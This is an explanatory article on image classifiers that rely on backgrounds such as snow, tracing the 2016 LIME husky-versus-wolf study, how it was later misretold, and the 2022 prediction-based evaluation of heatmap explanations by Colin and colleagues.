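# Do concept explanations help people predict what an image classifier will do? The Husky versus Wolf experiments and their pitfalls

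## Why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, and how explanations are meant to reveal it

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "wolf" or "husky", usually with a score for each possible label. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through many steps of arithmetic. A training procedure uses many labelled photographs to adjust the numbers that control these steps, called weights. The rule for telling wolves from huskies comes from this training, not from a programmer, and it is spread across millions of weights, so even the engineers who ran the training cannot simply read it off.

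An image classifier sometimes learns a rule about the wrong part of the picture. It may label a husky "wolf" because the dog is standing on snow, as were most of the wolves in its training photographs. Researchers have developed various methods, collectively called explanations, to reveal such rules, and the husky on snow has been a favourite test case since 2016. In the more demanding experiments, people study a classifier's outputs, some with explanations and others without, and then predict its outputs on new pictures. How much explanations help, and whether their form matters, are empirical questions. An explanation might be a heatmap laid over the photograph or a set of recognisable patterns such as snow and fur.

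### How training produces a shortcut

Suppose a training set holds 50 photographs of wolves, all on snow, and 50 of huskies, all on grass. Training feeds a photograph through the network, compares the output with the correct label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Any property of the pixels that separates the two groups will help reduce the error, including the shape of the muzzle and the amount of white snow in the lower half of the frame. The training procedure does not distinguish features of the animal from features of the background.

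A network that has picked up the rule "snow means wolf" gets all 100 photographs right. The trouble sits in the combinations that the training set lacks:

| | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 50 training photos; output "wolf", correct | no training photos; output "husky", wrong |
| Husky | no training photos; output "wolf", wrong | 50 training photos; output "husky", correct |

Only photographs of huskies on snow or wolves on grass can expose the snow rule. Photographs held back for a final test come from the same two piles as the training photographs, so they include neither. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, the rule scores 50%, no better than chance. Overall accuracy can hide the problem even when the data include a few exceptions. If two wolves on grass and two huskies on snow are added to the original 100 photographs, the rule still scores 96% while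 getting all four additions wrong. Researchers therefore often report overall accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of object and background the model handles worst.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains the general problem. A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general, so a rule based on it does well on standard tests and fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained on drawings in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. It sorted new drawings of the same kind easily, but did no better than chance once position no longer went with shape, because it had learned to sort by position. Shape would have fitted the training drawings just as well, and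 so would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The drawings contain no information about which of these rules people want the network to learn.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

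When the snow and the muzzle predict the label equally well, a network may learn to use the snow because it is the simpler cue. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and found that training consistently favoured some cues over others. They attribute this to the number of weight settings that implement each rule. Far more settings implement a simple rule, meaning one that can be specified by a short description, than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a simple rule. A patch of white is presumably simpler in this sense than the outline of a muzzle.

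### Shortcuts in models that nobody rigged

Researchers in the 2016 experiment deliberately trained a bad husky classifier by choosing photographs in which snow distinguished the wolves from the huskies. Models trained on large, varied collections of photographs rely less on backgrounds, but they still rely on them substantially.

An early measurement came from wildlife camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when heat or movement sets them off, so each has its own nearly constant background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on animal pictures from ten of these cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at the same locations and from nine new locations in the same region. Although the species were the same, the error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new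 ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut these rates by more than half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, which suggests that the backgrounds had caused some of the errors. But the error rate at the new locations was still more than twice as high, so the background outside the crop cannot fully explain the gap. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, and a crop still contains some ground.

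A widely used benchmark called Waterbirds isolates the background more cleanly, though its images are artificial. Its makers pasted landbirds and waterbirds onto pictures of land and water: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of these training images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained an ordinary network on them and got 93.6% accuracy on the test images overall, but 74.9% in the worst of the four groups. The network had learned a good deal about birds but also relied on the background. The 240 training images in which bird and background disagree, 5% of the total, had limited that reliance. When Roder and Schweighofer left them out, overall accuracy dropped to 68.4% and accuracy in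 the worst group to 33.4%.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) is the most thorough recent measurement of how backgrounds affect image classifiers, and it tests published models without modifying them. It uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has been a standard dataset for training and testing image classifiers for over a decade. The researchers cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them into 260 scenes from which they had erased the original object, making about 954,000 composites. For each composite, they computed how far the pasted object's class is from the erased object's class, using class similarities averaged over ten trained classifiers. They then ran 35 models on all the composites.

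Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew. All 35 models declined, by 9 to 19 percentage points and by 14.46 on average. Part of the decline arose because some cutouts and scenes are harder than others. After adjusting for that and for the object's size and position, Bersch and colleagues still found a drop of 9.93 points. They also tested scenes and objects separately. Six representative models named the missing object 13.3% of the time when shown only the scene with the object erased, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Their accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points when they were shown only the object on a plain or noisy background.

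These models therefore rely mainly on the object, with the background as a substantial second source of evidence. In a minority of scenes, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose as the mismatch between object and background grew. The steady decline in accuracy appears only when distance reflects how image-trained networks group the classes. Distances taken from a dictionary-style hierarchy of word meanings gave a differently shaped curve, so "unusual background" here means unusual according to the networks' groupings, which may differ from a person's.

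### Vision-language models

Many systems in use today are vision-language models, which are trained on images and text. CLIP, an older and still common type, was trained on images and their captions from the web. It classifies a photograph by checking which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a husky" or "a photo of a wolf", fits it best. Such models were trained on far more huskies in far more places than any purpose-built wolf detector, so one might hope that they no longer rely on backgrounds.

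Using a larger model does not seem to reduce reliance on backgrounds. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models of the CLIP type. On ImageNet, larger models did better, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. UrbanCars shows city and country cars against matching or clashing scenery, alongside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. There, size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy (0.05). Training data mattered more. Models trained on one filtered set of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% in the worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size.

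Roder and Schweighofer also tested ready-made models on the Waterbirds pictures without training them on the task. CLIP scored 31.5% in its worst group, below the ordinary network trained on the biased set. Qwen3-VL, a newer model that takes written instructions, scored 70.6% when told to ignore the background. Both did better on Spawrious, a set of artificial pictures of four dog breeds in settings such as desert, jungle and snow. CLIP's worst-group accuracy there ranged from about 80% to 92% across six versions of the test. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this partly to the number of dog pictures in the training data. If they are right, a modern model may well label a husky on snow correctly but mislabel an animal that people photograph less often.

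Models that answer questions in full sentences can also be misled by the scene around an object. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about which objects appear in a picture. On 50 questions where the scene suggested the right answer (is there a baseball bat on this baseball field?), it scored 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When they kept the pictures but asked about different objects, so that the scene suggested the wrong answer, the score fell to about 61. Fifty questions is a small sample. On the full benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored about 79, with errors such as missing a train in an office. Some of those misses may not be due to the scene, because the selection procedure favours objects that take up less of the picture, and small objects are easy to overlook in any setting.

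Models can also make the converse error of reporting an object because its usual surroundings are present. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), an unmodified model reported absent objects in 56% to 65% of pictures that showed only the typical context. Retraining aimed at the problem reduced this to between 12% and 23%. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) also reports that models often still confirmed an object's presence after researchers had removed it from the picture.

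Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 naturally occurring shortcuts, some involving backgrounds and others involving objects that usually appear together. None of the 15 models they tested got more than 37.9% of the original questions right, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the same models got 64% to 85% right. The results overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because Yang and colleagues started from questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong, but the errors do carry over to other companies' models.

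Using the background is not always a fault. People also recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, and the scene is good evidence when an object is half hidden. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that removing the background helped vision-language models when the object was plainly visible, but that the background provided useful hints when the object was masked. Models also differ, so finding out how a particular model uses snow requires examining that model. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA named objects correctly 62% of the time in full scenes and 71% with the background removed, while InternVL did better with the background left in.

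### A person pasted into sixty husky pictures

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) did this for two very similar-looking sled dogs, the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute. Their model had no deliberately planted bias. It was a ResNet50, a standard network design, trained on ImageNet in a way that makes it harder to fool with tiny pixel changes.

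They first used their own method to find the six image patterns that counted most towards each breed. The two sets were nearly indistinguishable, consisting of noses, eyes, ears and fur. They then searched for six patterns that favour malamute over husky. Three of these had little to do with the breed. One showed dog feet on grass, another showed grass, and the third looked like the tops of human heads.

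That suggested an experiment. Herdt and Otero Baguer took 60 pictures that the model had labelled Siberian husky and pasted the same person into the bottom right corner of each. As a check they also pasted in a black patch instead, in case merely covering part of the picture made the difference. The model's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, came out as follows:

| | Siberian husky | Alaskan malamute |
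|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| Person pasted in | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Black patch pasted in | 0.342 | 0.189 |

With a person in the corner, the husky score no longer led on average. The black patch lowered both scores a little but left the husky well ahead, so the person made the difference, even though a bystander has no bearing on a dog's breed. The result is modest because the averages do not show how many of the 60 labels flipped, and because the person was cut from a picture the model had labelled malamute, so the cutout might carry something else from that picture.

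### Kinds of explanation

The patterns that led Herdt and Otero Baguer to their experiment are one kind of explanation. A more common kind is the attribution map, a heatmap showing which parts of an image most affected the model's output. For the photograph of a husky on snow, the map might show the dog in dull blue and the ground around its paws in bright red.

A concept explanation shows recurring patterns that people can recognise and how much each one weighs in the classifier's decision. For example, it might contain two rows of small squares cut from many photographs. The upper row is all snow, and a long bar beside it marks a large weight towards "wolf". The lower row is all pointed ears, with a short bar. In some methods a person proposes the pattern, such as stripes for the class "zebra", while other methods find the patterns automatically.

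Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes the difference between attribution maps and concepts as one between "where" and "what". Red on a dog's head shows the location but not whether the ears, the eyes or the texture of the fur affected the output, and each possibility leads to different expectations about the next picture. Fel reports that attribution maps were enough for people to spot biases in simple settings but of little use in complicated ones, which motivated his work on concepts. The snow behind a wolf is one of the simplest biases, because when the red falls on the ground, there is hardly anything there except snow. Concepts should therefore add less in the husky task than in almost any other.

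Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the model labelling a photograph "wolf" because of the snow in its lower left corner. A global explanation describes what the model uses for a whole class, such as a ranked list for "wolf" with snow at the top and grey fur further down. Attribution maps are normally local, so a viewer has to compare several to infer a general rule. Concept explanations can be local or global.

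An explanation of any kind can be wrong about the model. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how well an explanation reflects what actually drives the output. Some heatmap methods are so unfaithful that they produce similar pictures for a trained network and for one with random weights. Herdt and Otero Baguer checked their own method by joining the six patterns for a class into a single picture and feeding it back to the model, expecting the model to assign the picture to that class. The picture made from the first set of malamute patterns scored 0.37 for Eskimo dog and only 0.14 for malamute. Using the patterns chosen to separate malamutes from huskies, which included grass and human heads, raised the malamute score to 0.50.

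### Why researchers ask people to predict the model

An explanation can be faithful to a network and still be useless to the person reading it. A printout of every weight would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could learn anything from it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue that we can judge faithfulness and usefulness together by testing whether people can predict what the model will do. They start from the kind of simple formula that most researchers accept as understandable. Such a formula is understandable because someone who has studied it can work out its answer for a new case. By the same standard, a person understands a network's rule to the extent that they can use it to predict the network's outputs on new pictures. Researchers call this simulatability, and an experiment that measures it is a prediction test. Colin and colleagues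 measure the benefit of an explanation with a Utility score, which compares the accuracy of people who trained with explanations to that of people who trained without them.

The argument has support in psychology, where many researchers hold that explanations serve to help people learn something they can apply to new cases. Predicting a classifier's errors is also useful in practice, since someone who expects it to fail on images with snow can avoid using it on them.

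Predicting a model's output is different from classifying the picture oneself. A competent person shown a husky on snow will call it a husky, but should predict that the snow-rule model will output "wolf". The two answers differ only when the model is wrong, so if its errors are rare, participants who know nothing about the model can predict it well by simply naming each animal. In the earlier example of 104 photographs, four of them with rare combinations of animal and background, they would match the model's output 96% of the time. A prediction test therefore needs plenty of huskies on snow and wolves on grass, or it mostly measures whether participants can tell the animals apart. Colin and colleagues also withhold the true labels during training because, they argue, the labels serve no purpose in the task and can bias participants.

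Trusting a classifier is different from being able to predict what it will do. The 2016 experiment measured whether participants trusted the classifier, and a good explanation should have lowered that trust by showing that the classifier relied on snow to detect wolves. Trust can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model's rule, such as a confident tone or a tidy display. Liking an explanation is also a poor guide to how well people can predict the classifier. A heatmap centred on the dog's face looks sensible and will please most viewers, but if the network used the snow, those viewers will mispredict its output for the next husky in winter.

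If participants in a prediction test can see the explanation while they predict, it may reveal the model's answer, as a heatmap would if it used one colour for "wolf" and another for "husky". This problem, called label leakage, lets people score well without learning anything about how the model works. Colin and colleagues avoid it by showing explanations only during training and then testing people on images alone.

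People can take shortcuts too. A participant might wrongly conclude that the model labels bright pictures "wolf" and still predict its labels almost perfectly, as long as the snowy pictures in the test are also the bright ones. Only a picture that is bright without snow or snowy without being bright, such as a husky on a pale beach or a wolf on snow at dusk, would show that the participant had learned the wrong rule.

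## The original wolf and husky experiment of 2016

The example of the husky on snow comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which presents LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining a single output of any classifier of text or images. The paper also reports several experiments on whether LIME's explanations help people. The last of these, the husky study, tested whether 27 participants trusted a bad classifier and whether they could work out what it was relying on.

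### How LIME explains one picture

LIME does not use the classifier's weights. It only submits pictures and records the scores that come back, so it works with any classifier, which is what "model-agnostic" means. For a photograph that the classifier has labelled "wolf", the procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the photograph into patches of neighbouring, similar-looking pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
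3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for "wolf".
4. Fit a simple formula that estimates the score from the patches left visible. Each patch gets a weight, most weights must be zero, and copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit.

Suppose a photograph has three patches, the dog, the trees and the snow, and the classifier gives "wolf" a score of 0.9 whenever the snow is visible and 0 whenever grey covers it. The best-fitting formula then gives the snow a weight of 0.9 and the other two patches a weight of 0. The viewer sees the photograph with the dog and the trees greyed out.

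Written as mathematics, the explanation ξ(x) of a photograph x is the formula g that minimises an error plus a penalty for complexity:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over all altered copies

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the photograph to explain |
| z′ | a list of ones and zeros, one per patch: 1 if the patch is visible, 0 if it is hidden |
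| z | the altered copy of the photograph that matches z′ |
| f(z) | the classifier's score for the chosen class on that copy |
| g(z′) | the formula's estimate of that score: the sum of the weights of the visible patches |
| G | the set of formulas allowed, here all weighted sums of this kind |
| πₓ(z) | how much the copy counts: exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the influence fades |
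| Ω(g) | the penalty: zero if at most K patches have a non-zero weight, infinite otherwise |

The factor πₓ(z) makes the method local. The formula only has to match the classifier on pictures close to this one, so another photograph may get very different weights. Checking every possible set of K patches would take too long, so LIME picks the K patches with Lasso, a type of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

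Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits of this approach. No selection of visible patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. A weighted sum also fails when the effect of one patch depends heavily on another. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives an example of the second problem, using the husky photograph from the 2016 paper and a standard ImageNet network. LIME gave the two most important patches weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the network's score for "Eskimo dog" was 77%, and uncovering the second raised it by only 4 points.

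The result can also depend on what replaces a hidden patch. The version of LIME that Sokol and Flach examined uses the patch's average colour. For snow, that colour is off-white, which still looks like snow. When they hid all patches but one in this way, "Eskimo dog" was still the network's top prediction, at 77%. When they used black instead, "Eskimo dog" fell to 9% and "Siberian husky" came top with 59%. They concluded that the snow in the 2016 explanation might matter less than Ribeiro and colleagues thought.

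That conclusion seems too strong. Sokol and Flach tested a different classifier from the one in the 2016 study, and the 2016 paper describes greying patches out, which does remove the white. An off-white filling would also be more likely to hide a classifier's reliance on snow than to create a false sign of it. But they are right that a LIME picture depends partly on settings the viewer never sees. Van Busschbach reached a similar view in a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (2023), after rebuilding a snow-biased classifier. LIME again highlighted mostly white patches in the lower half of the snowy pictures, but the results were unstable and varied with the settings.

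LIME's explanations are attribution maps made of patches, so the husky study did not test concept explanations. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues could summarise a classifier's behaviour across many documents, because a word such as "Posting" is the same feature wherever it occurs. Patches from different photographs have no shared label that identifies them as the same feature, and Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem for later work. Participants in the husky study had to notice for themselves that the highlighted patches in different photographs were all snow.

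### Ten predictions, shown twice

Ribeiro and colleagues write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to see whether people could detect the fault. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed each photograph through the first stages of Google's pre-trained Inception network and trained a logistic regression on the output of its first max-pooling layer. Logistic regression multiplies each number in that output by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

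Early layers of such networks mostly respond to edges, colours and simple textures. A classifier built on those layers and trained on 20 photographs was unlikely to learn what distinguishes a wolf's face from a husky's. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It may therefore have relied on brightness near the lower edge as much as on snow.

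Each participant then saw ten of the classifier's predictions on test photographs:

| | Number shown | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 4 | "wolf", correct |
| Husky without snow | 4 | "husky", correct |
| Wolf without snow | 1 | "husky", wrong |
| Husky on snow | 1 | "wolf", wrong |

The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. The researchers then showed them the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each participant had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

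| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or an equivalent | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations and with how a model can fail on new data. That is sensible, but it means the results come from people who had probably heard of this kind of failure before the experiment. The 12 who mentioned snow before seeing the explanations also speculated about other patterns. After seeing the explanations, participants were much more certain that the classifier was using snow.

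### What the figures can support

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, but this matters less for the snow answers than for the fall in trust. At least 13 people who had not mentioned snow in the first round did so in the second, and at most two switched the other way. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to switch in either direction, a shift this lopsided would occur less than 0.3% of the time. For the fall in trust, the same calculation gives between about 2% and 9%, depending on how many people switched each way, which can't be determined from the published totals.

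The experiment had no control group, a problem that a bigger sample would not have fixed. Everyone answered first without explanations and then with them. In the second round, participants also had another look at the same ten photographs, and hearing the same questions again can suggest to people that their first answer was not good enough. These differences alone are unlikely to have raised the count from 12 to 25, but it is impossible to tell how many of the additional 13 participants gave their answer because of LIME. One comparison group could have seen the photographs twice without explanations. Another could have seen randomly chosen patches highlighted, to check whether highlighting any part of the picture makes people think harder about backgrounds.

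Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, make a related complaint that two text experiments in the same paper as the husky study had neither a no-explanation condition nor significance tests. Those experiments at least compared different ways of producing or selecting explanations, whereas the husky study did not compare LIME with any other method. Guestrin (2022) still presented the husky study to Stanford students under the heading "Did explanations help with wolf problem?", above a chart of the before and after percentages. The chart shows that answers changed between the rounds, which is a weaker finding than that explanations helped.

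The task was also easy. Naming the animal correctly predicts eight of the ten outputs, while the snow rule predicts all ten, and participants could see the two exceptions. Nearly half of them spotted the pattern without help, and after LIME all but two of the 27 mentioned it. If Ribeiro and colleagues had added a third round with concepts, the count could have risen by two people at most, which leaves almost no room to show that a better explanation helps.

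The answers about trust are harder to interpret than those about snow. Before seeing any explanation, 17 of the 27 participants did not trust the classifier, and they had a good reason unrelated to snow, because it had just misclassified two of ten photographs. After the explanations, the number who trusted it fell from ten to three. Explanations that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same drop, which looks like progress here because this classifier deserved no trust. To rule out such general suspicion, the study also needed a sound classifier, for which good explanations should maintain or raise trust.

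Ribeiro and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that explanations can also raise trust. Their example is a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Inception labelled "electric guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, which made the mistake look reasonable. They did not test this example on participants. Their text experiment came closer to testing whether explanations help people tell a good model from a bad one, because it asked participants to choose between two classifiers, one of which generalised better (69.0% against 57.3% accuracy on newly collected web pages). Most chose correctly from the explanations. In the husky study, participants could give the right answer simply by distrusting any model they were shown.

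Because the researchers planted the fault deliberately, they knew what the classifier relied on and could mark the participants' answers right or wrong, which is difficult with a model whose faults are unknown. But the fault they planted was about as favourable to LIME as a fault could be. The classifier relied on one large, easily named cue that filled whole patches of the picture, which is the form that LIME can display. The sepia classifier from their own list of limits would have been a much harder test, as would a classifier that used snow together with the shape of the ears, or one with a shortcut that the participants had no word for.

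Finally, the questionnaire tested whether students could describe the classifier's cue, which is a different skill from predicting its outputs. A student who wrote "it uses the background" counted as having the insight, although that answer does not specify which backgrounds lead to "wolf". Even the answer "snow" leaves some cases open. For example, a classifier that relied on brightness at the bottom of the frame would label a wolf "husky" if it stood on dark grass with snowy mountains behind it. Colin and colleagues later rebuilt the task so that participants had to predict outputs on new photographs.

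### How a planted fault became an accidental discovery

Many people know the husky study only from retellings, some of which are inaccurate. Alqaraawi and colleagues state correctly that the bias was intentional, but they write that participants first saw "ten incorrect predictions", when eight of the ten were correct. The error matters because 10 of the 27 participants initially trusted the classifier, which would be baffling if they had just seen it fail ten times in a row. Its eight correct predictions made it look plausible.

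A more common change is to omit that the researchers planted the fault. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019), the opening paper in a widely read volume on the subject, cites the 2016 paper as showing that "current deep neural networks" tell wolves from huskies mainly by the snow. But the 2016 classifier was a logistic regression that the researchers had deliberately trained on 20 selected photographs so that it would fail, so its behaviour is not evidence of what networks learn in ordinary training.

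*Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021), a feature from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, changes the story further. In this version, scientists build a program that seems to work but fails badly on new photographs. The feature replaces the snow with a difference in setting, with most of the huskies indoors and most of the wolves outdoors, and credits explainable AI with pinpointing the problem.

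This story closely resembles an older one, in which the army trains a network to find tanks in photographs and later discovers that it has learned to recognise the weather or the time of day. An online essay, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collects versions of the tank story going back decades and concludes that it probably never happened. One version, a 2017 article, presents the wolf classifier as a network that simply learned the wrong thing. The essay traces that account to Ribeiro and colleagues, but they had made the classifier bad on purpose.

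One such account came from UCI Applied Innovation, part of the University of California, Irvine, which reported in 2017 on a talk by Sameer Singh, who co-wrote the LIME paper. According to the report, one of Singh's students had put together a wolf and dog classifier in a few hours, and it seemed to work at first. The report then gives figures from a different study, in which people predicted a model's behaviour with about 60% accuracy without explanations and over 90% with them, and took roughly half the time or less. These figures cannot come from the husky study, because they were obtained from crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while the husky participants were graduate students who made no predictions. A reader of the report could easily conclude that explanations had made people better at predicting the husky classifier, which nobody had yet tested.

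Teachers have also adapted the example. A worksheet on FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Explainable AI* (2025) reverses it, putting the huskies in the snow and the wolves in the woods. The change is harmless in a worksheet because the reversed version shows equally well how a background can mislead a model.

The accidental version is more misleading when people use it as evidence, because it makes the study seem to show that an explanation uncovered a fault nobody knew about. Samek and Müller describe a better example of that in the same passage as the huskies. A winning entry in PASCAL VOC, an image recognition competition, recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse photographs. The organisers and participants had overlooked the watermark for years. The LIME paper also has a better example, from a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity"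 and "Atheism". The classifier scored 94% on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

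## Turning the task into a prediction test: the 2022 study by Colin and colleagues

Ribeiro and colleagues had asked students whether they trusted the husky classifier, whereas Colin and colleagues asked crowd workers to predict its output on new photographs. Their study also included a task with leaves and one with foxes. The paper appeared online in December 2021 and at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2022.

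The study tested only heatmaps, not concept explanations. But later researchers tried concepts on the same tasks, and the failure of heatmaps on the foxes led to a common argument for concepts, that people need to know what a model responds to in an image as well as where.

### What a participant did

The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. They began with a practice task and a short quiz on the instructions. In the husky task, the main experiment then went as follows:

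1. The participant sees five photographs, each with the model's output, "husky" or "wolf". In most groups a heatmap comes with each one. The participant tries to work out how the model decides.
2. The participant sees seven new photographs, with neither output nor heatmap, and chooses the output that the model would give. A panel holds the last five training examples, so nobody has to rely on memory.
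3. Both steps repeat twice with fresh photographs.

Each person studied 15 examples and made 21 predictions in total. Colin and colleagues also mixed in catch trials, which repeated a training photograph whose answer was still shown in the panel. Anyone who got those wrong was probably not paying attention.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. The baseline group saw photographs and outputs only, and a control group saw heatmaps that had nothing to do with the model. The other six groups each saw one kind of attribution map:

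| Method | How it makes the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Saliency | measures how much the model's score changes when each pixel changes very slightly |
| Gradient × Input | multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's own value |
| Integrated Gradients | adds up the sensitivities as the picture fades in from a blank image |
| SmoothGrad | averages the Saliency maps of many copies of the picture with random noise added |
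| Grad-CAM | combines the responses of a late layer of the network into a coarse, blurry map |
| Occlusion | covers one patch at a time and records how far the score drops |

The list does not include LIME, the method from the 2016 study. Occlusion is the most similar method on the list, since both hide parts of the picture and measure how the score changes.

The paper reports 1,150 participants, but its analysis covers only 723 of them (242 for the huskies, 240 for the leaves and 241 for the foxes). Colin and colleagues excluded the other 427, or 37%, as uncooperative. They do not break the exclusions down by group or by reason. If a confusing heatmap made more people give up or fail a catch trial, the people left in that group would be more attentive than those in the baseline group, and the heatmap would seem more helpful than it was. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published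 figures are not enough to rule it out. Each comparison between a heatmap and the baseline involves about 60 people.

### What the design rules out

In the 2016 study, participants could have predicted eight of the ten outputs by naming the animal. Colin and colleagues chose husky and wolf photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Naming the animal would then predict only 50% of the outputs, which is chance, while the background rule should still predict close to 100%. They balanced the fox images in the same way but not the leaf images, because they reasoned that ordinary people know too little botany for prior knowledge to help.

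Because of this balance, participants repeatedly see the model label huskies as wolves, which gives attentive ones a hint that it is not using the animal to classify the image. The baseline group gets the same hint, so the comparison stays fair.

Hiding the heatmaps during the test prevents label leakage, so participants need a rule that they can carry over to a new picture.

Each participant belonged to only one group, so nobody saw the same photographs twice, unlike the students in 2016. Colin and colleagues criticise a more recent prediction test on tables of data for the same weakness, because its participants always saw the examples without explanations first. Separate groups also make the experiment easy to extend, because testing a new method on one task requires only one new group and costs about $50. But people recruited a year or two later may differ from the original baseline group.

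The control group accounts for another possibility, that any colourful overlay makes people study the photographs harder. Its heatmaps came from an algorithm that marks whatever stands out to the eye, without using the model. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the same reason for the control. The overlay did not help on the huskies, where the control group averaged 58.6% against the baseline group's 61.6%, or on the foxes, where it averaged 56.1% against 59.9%. On the leaves, the control group did slightly better than the baseline, with 76.7% against 75.2%.

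These results are too weak to support Colin and colleagues' suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The differences between the control and the baseline are small and do not all point the same way, and none is among the significant results they report. If the drop on the huskies is real, it is likely because the dog usually stands out in a photograph of a dog, so the control map would have drawn people's eyes away from the snow.

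### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues measure the benefit of an explanation as a ratio:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here x is a new picture and f(x) is the model's output for it. The top line is the probability that a person who trained on K examples with explanations predicts that output correctly. The bottom line is the same probability for a person who trained without explanations. The zero is slightly misleading because the baseline group also trained on the same K examples. The formula does not include the picture's true label.

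K was 5, 10 and 15 after the three sessions. For Grad-CAM on the huskies, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Baseline accuracy | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Ratio | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 |

The three ratios average 1.34, which is the published Utility score. (The paper defines the overall score as the area under the curve of the ratios, but a plain average reproduces the published scores to within about 0.01.) The Grad-CAM group made about a third more correct predictions than the baseline group, or roughly 17 out of 21 instead of 13.

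A ratio is convenient, but it also depends on how accurate the baseline group was. Between the second and third sessions, the Grad-CAM group's accuracy fell slightly, yet its ratio rose because the baseline group's accuracy fell further. The accuracy of the same 30 or so baseline participants is also the denominator for every method. If they had averaged 65% instead of 61.6%, Grad-CAM's score would have been about 1.27, and the other five methods' scores would have been lower too.

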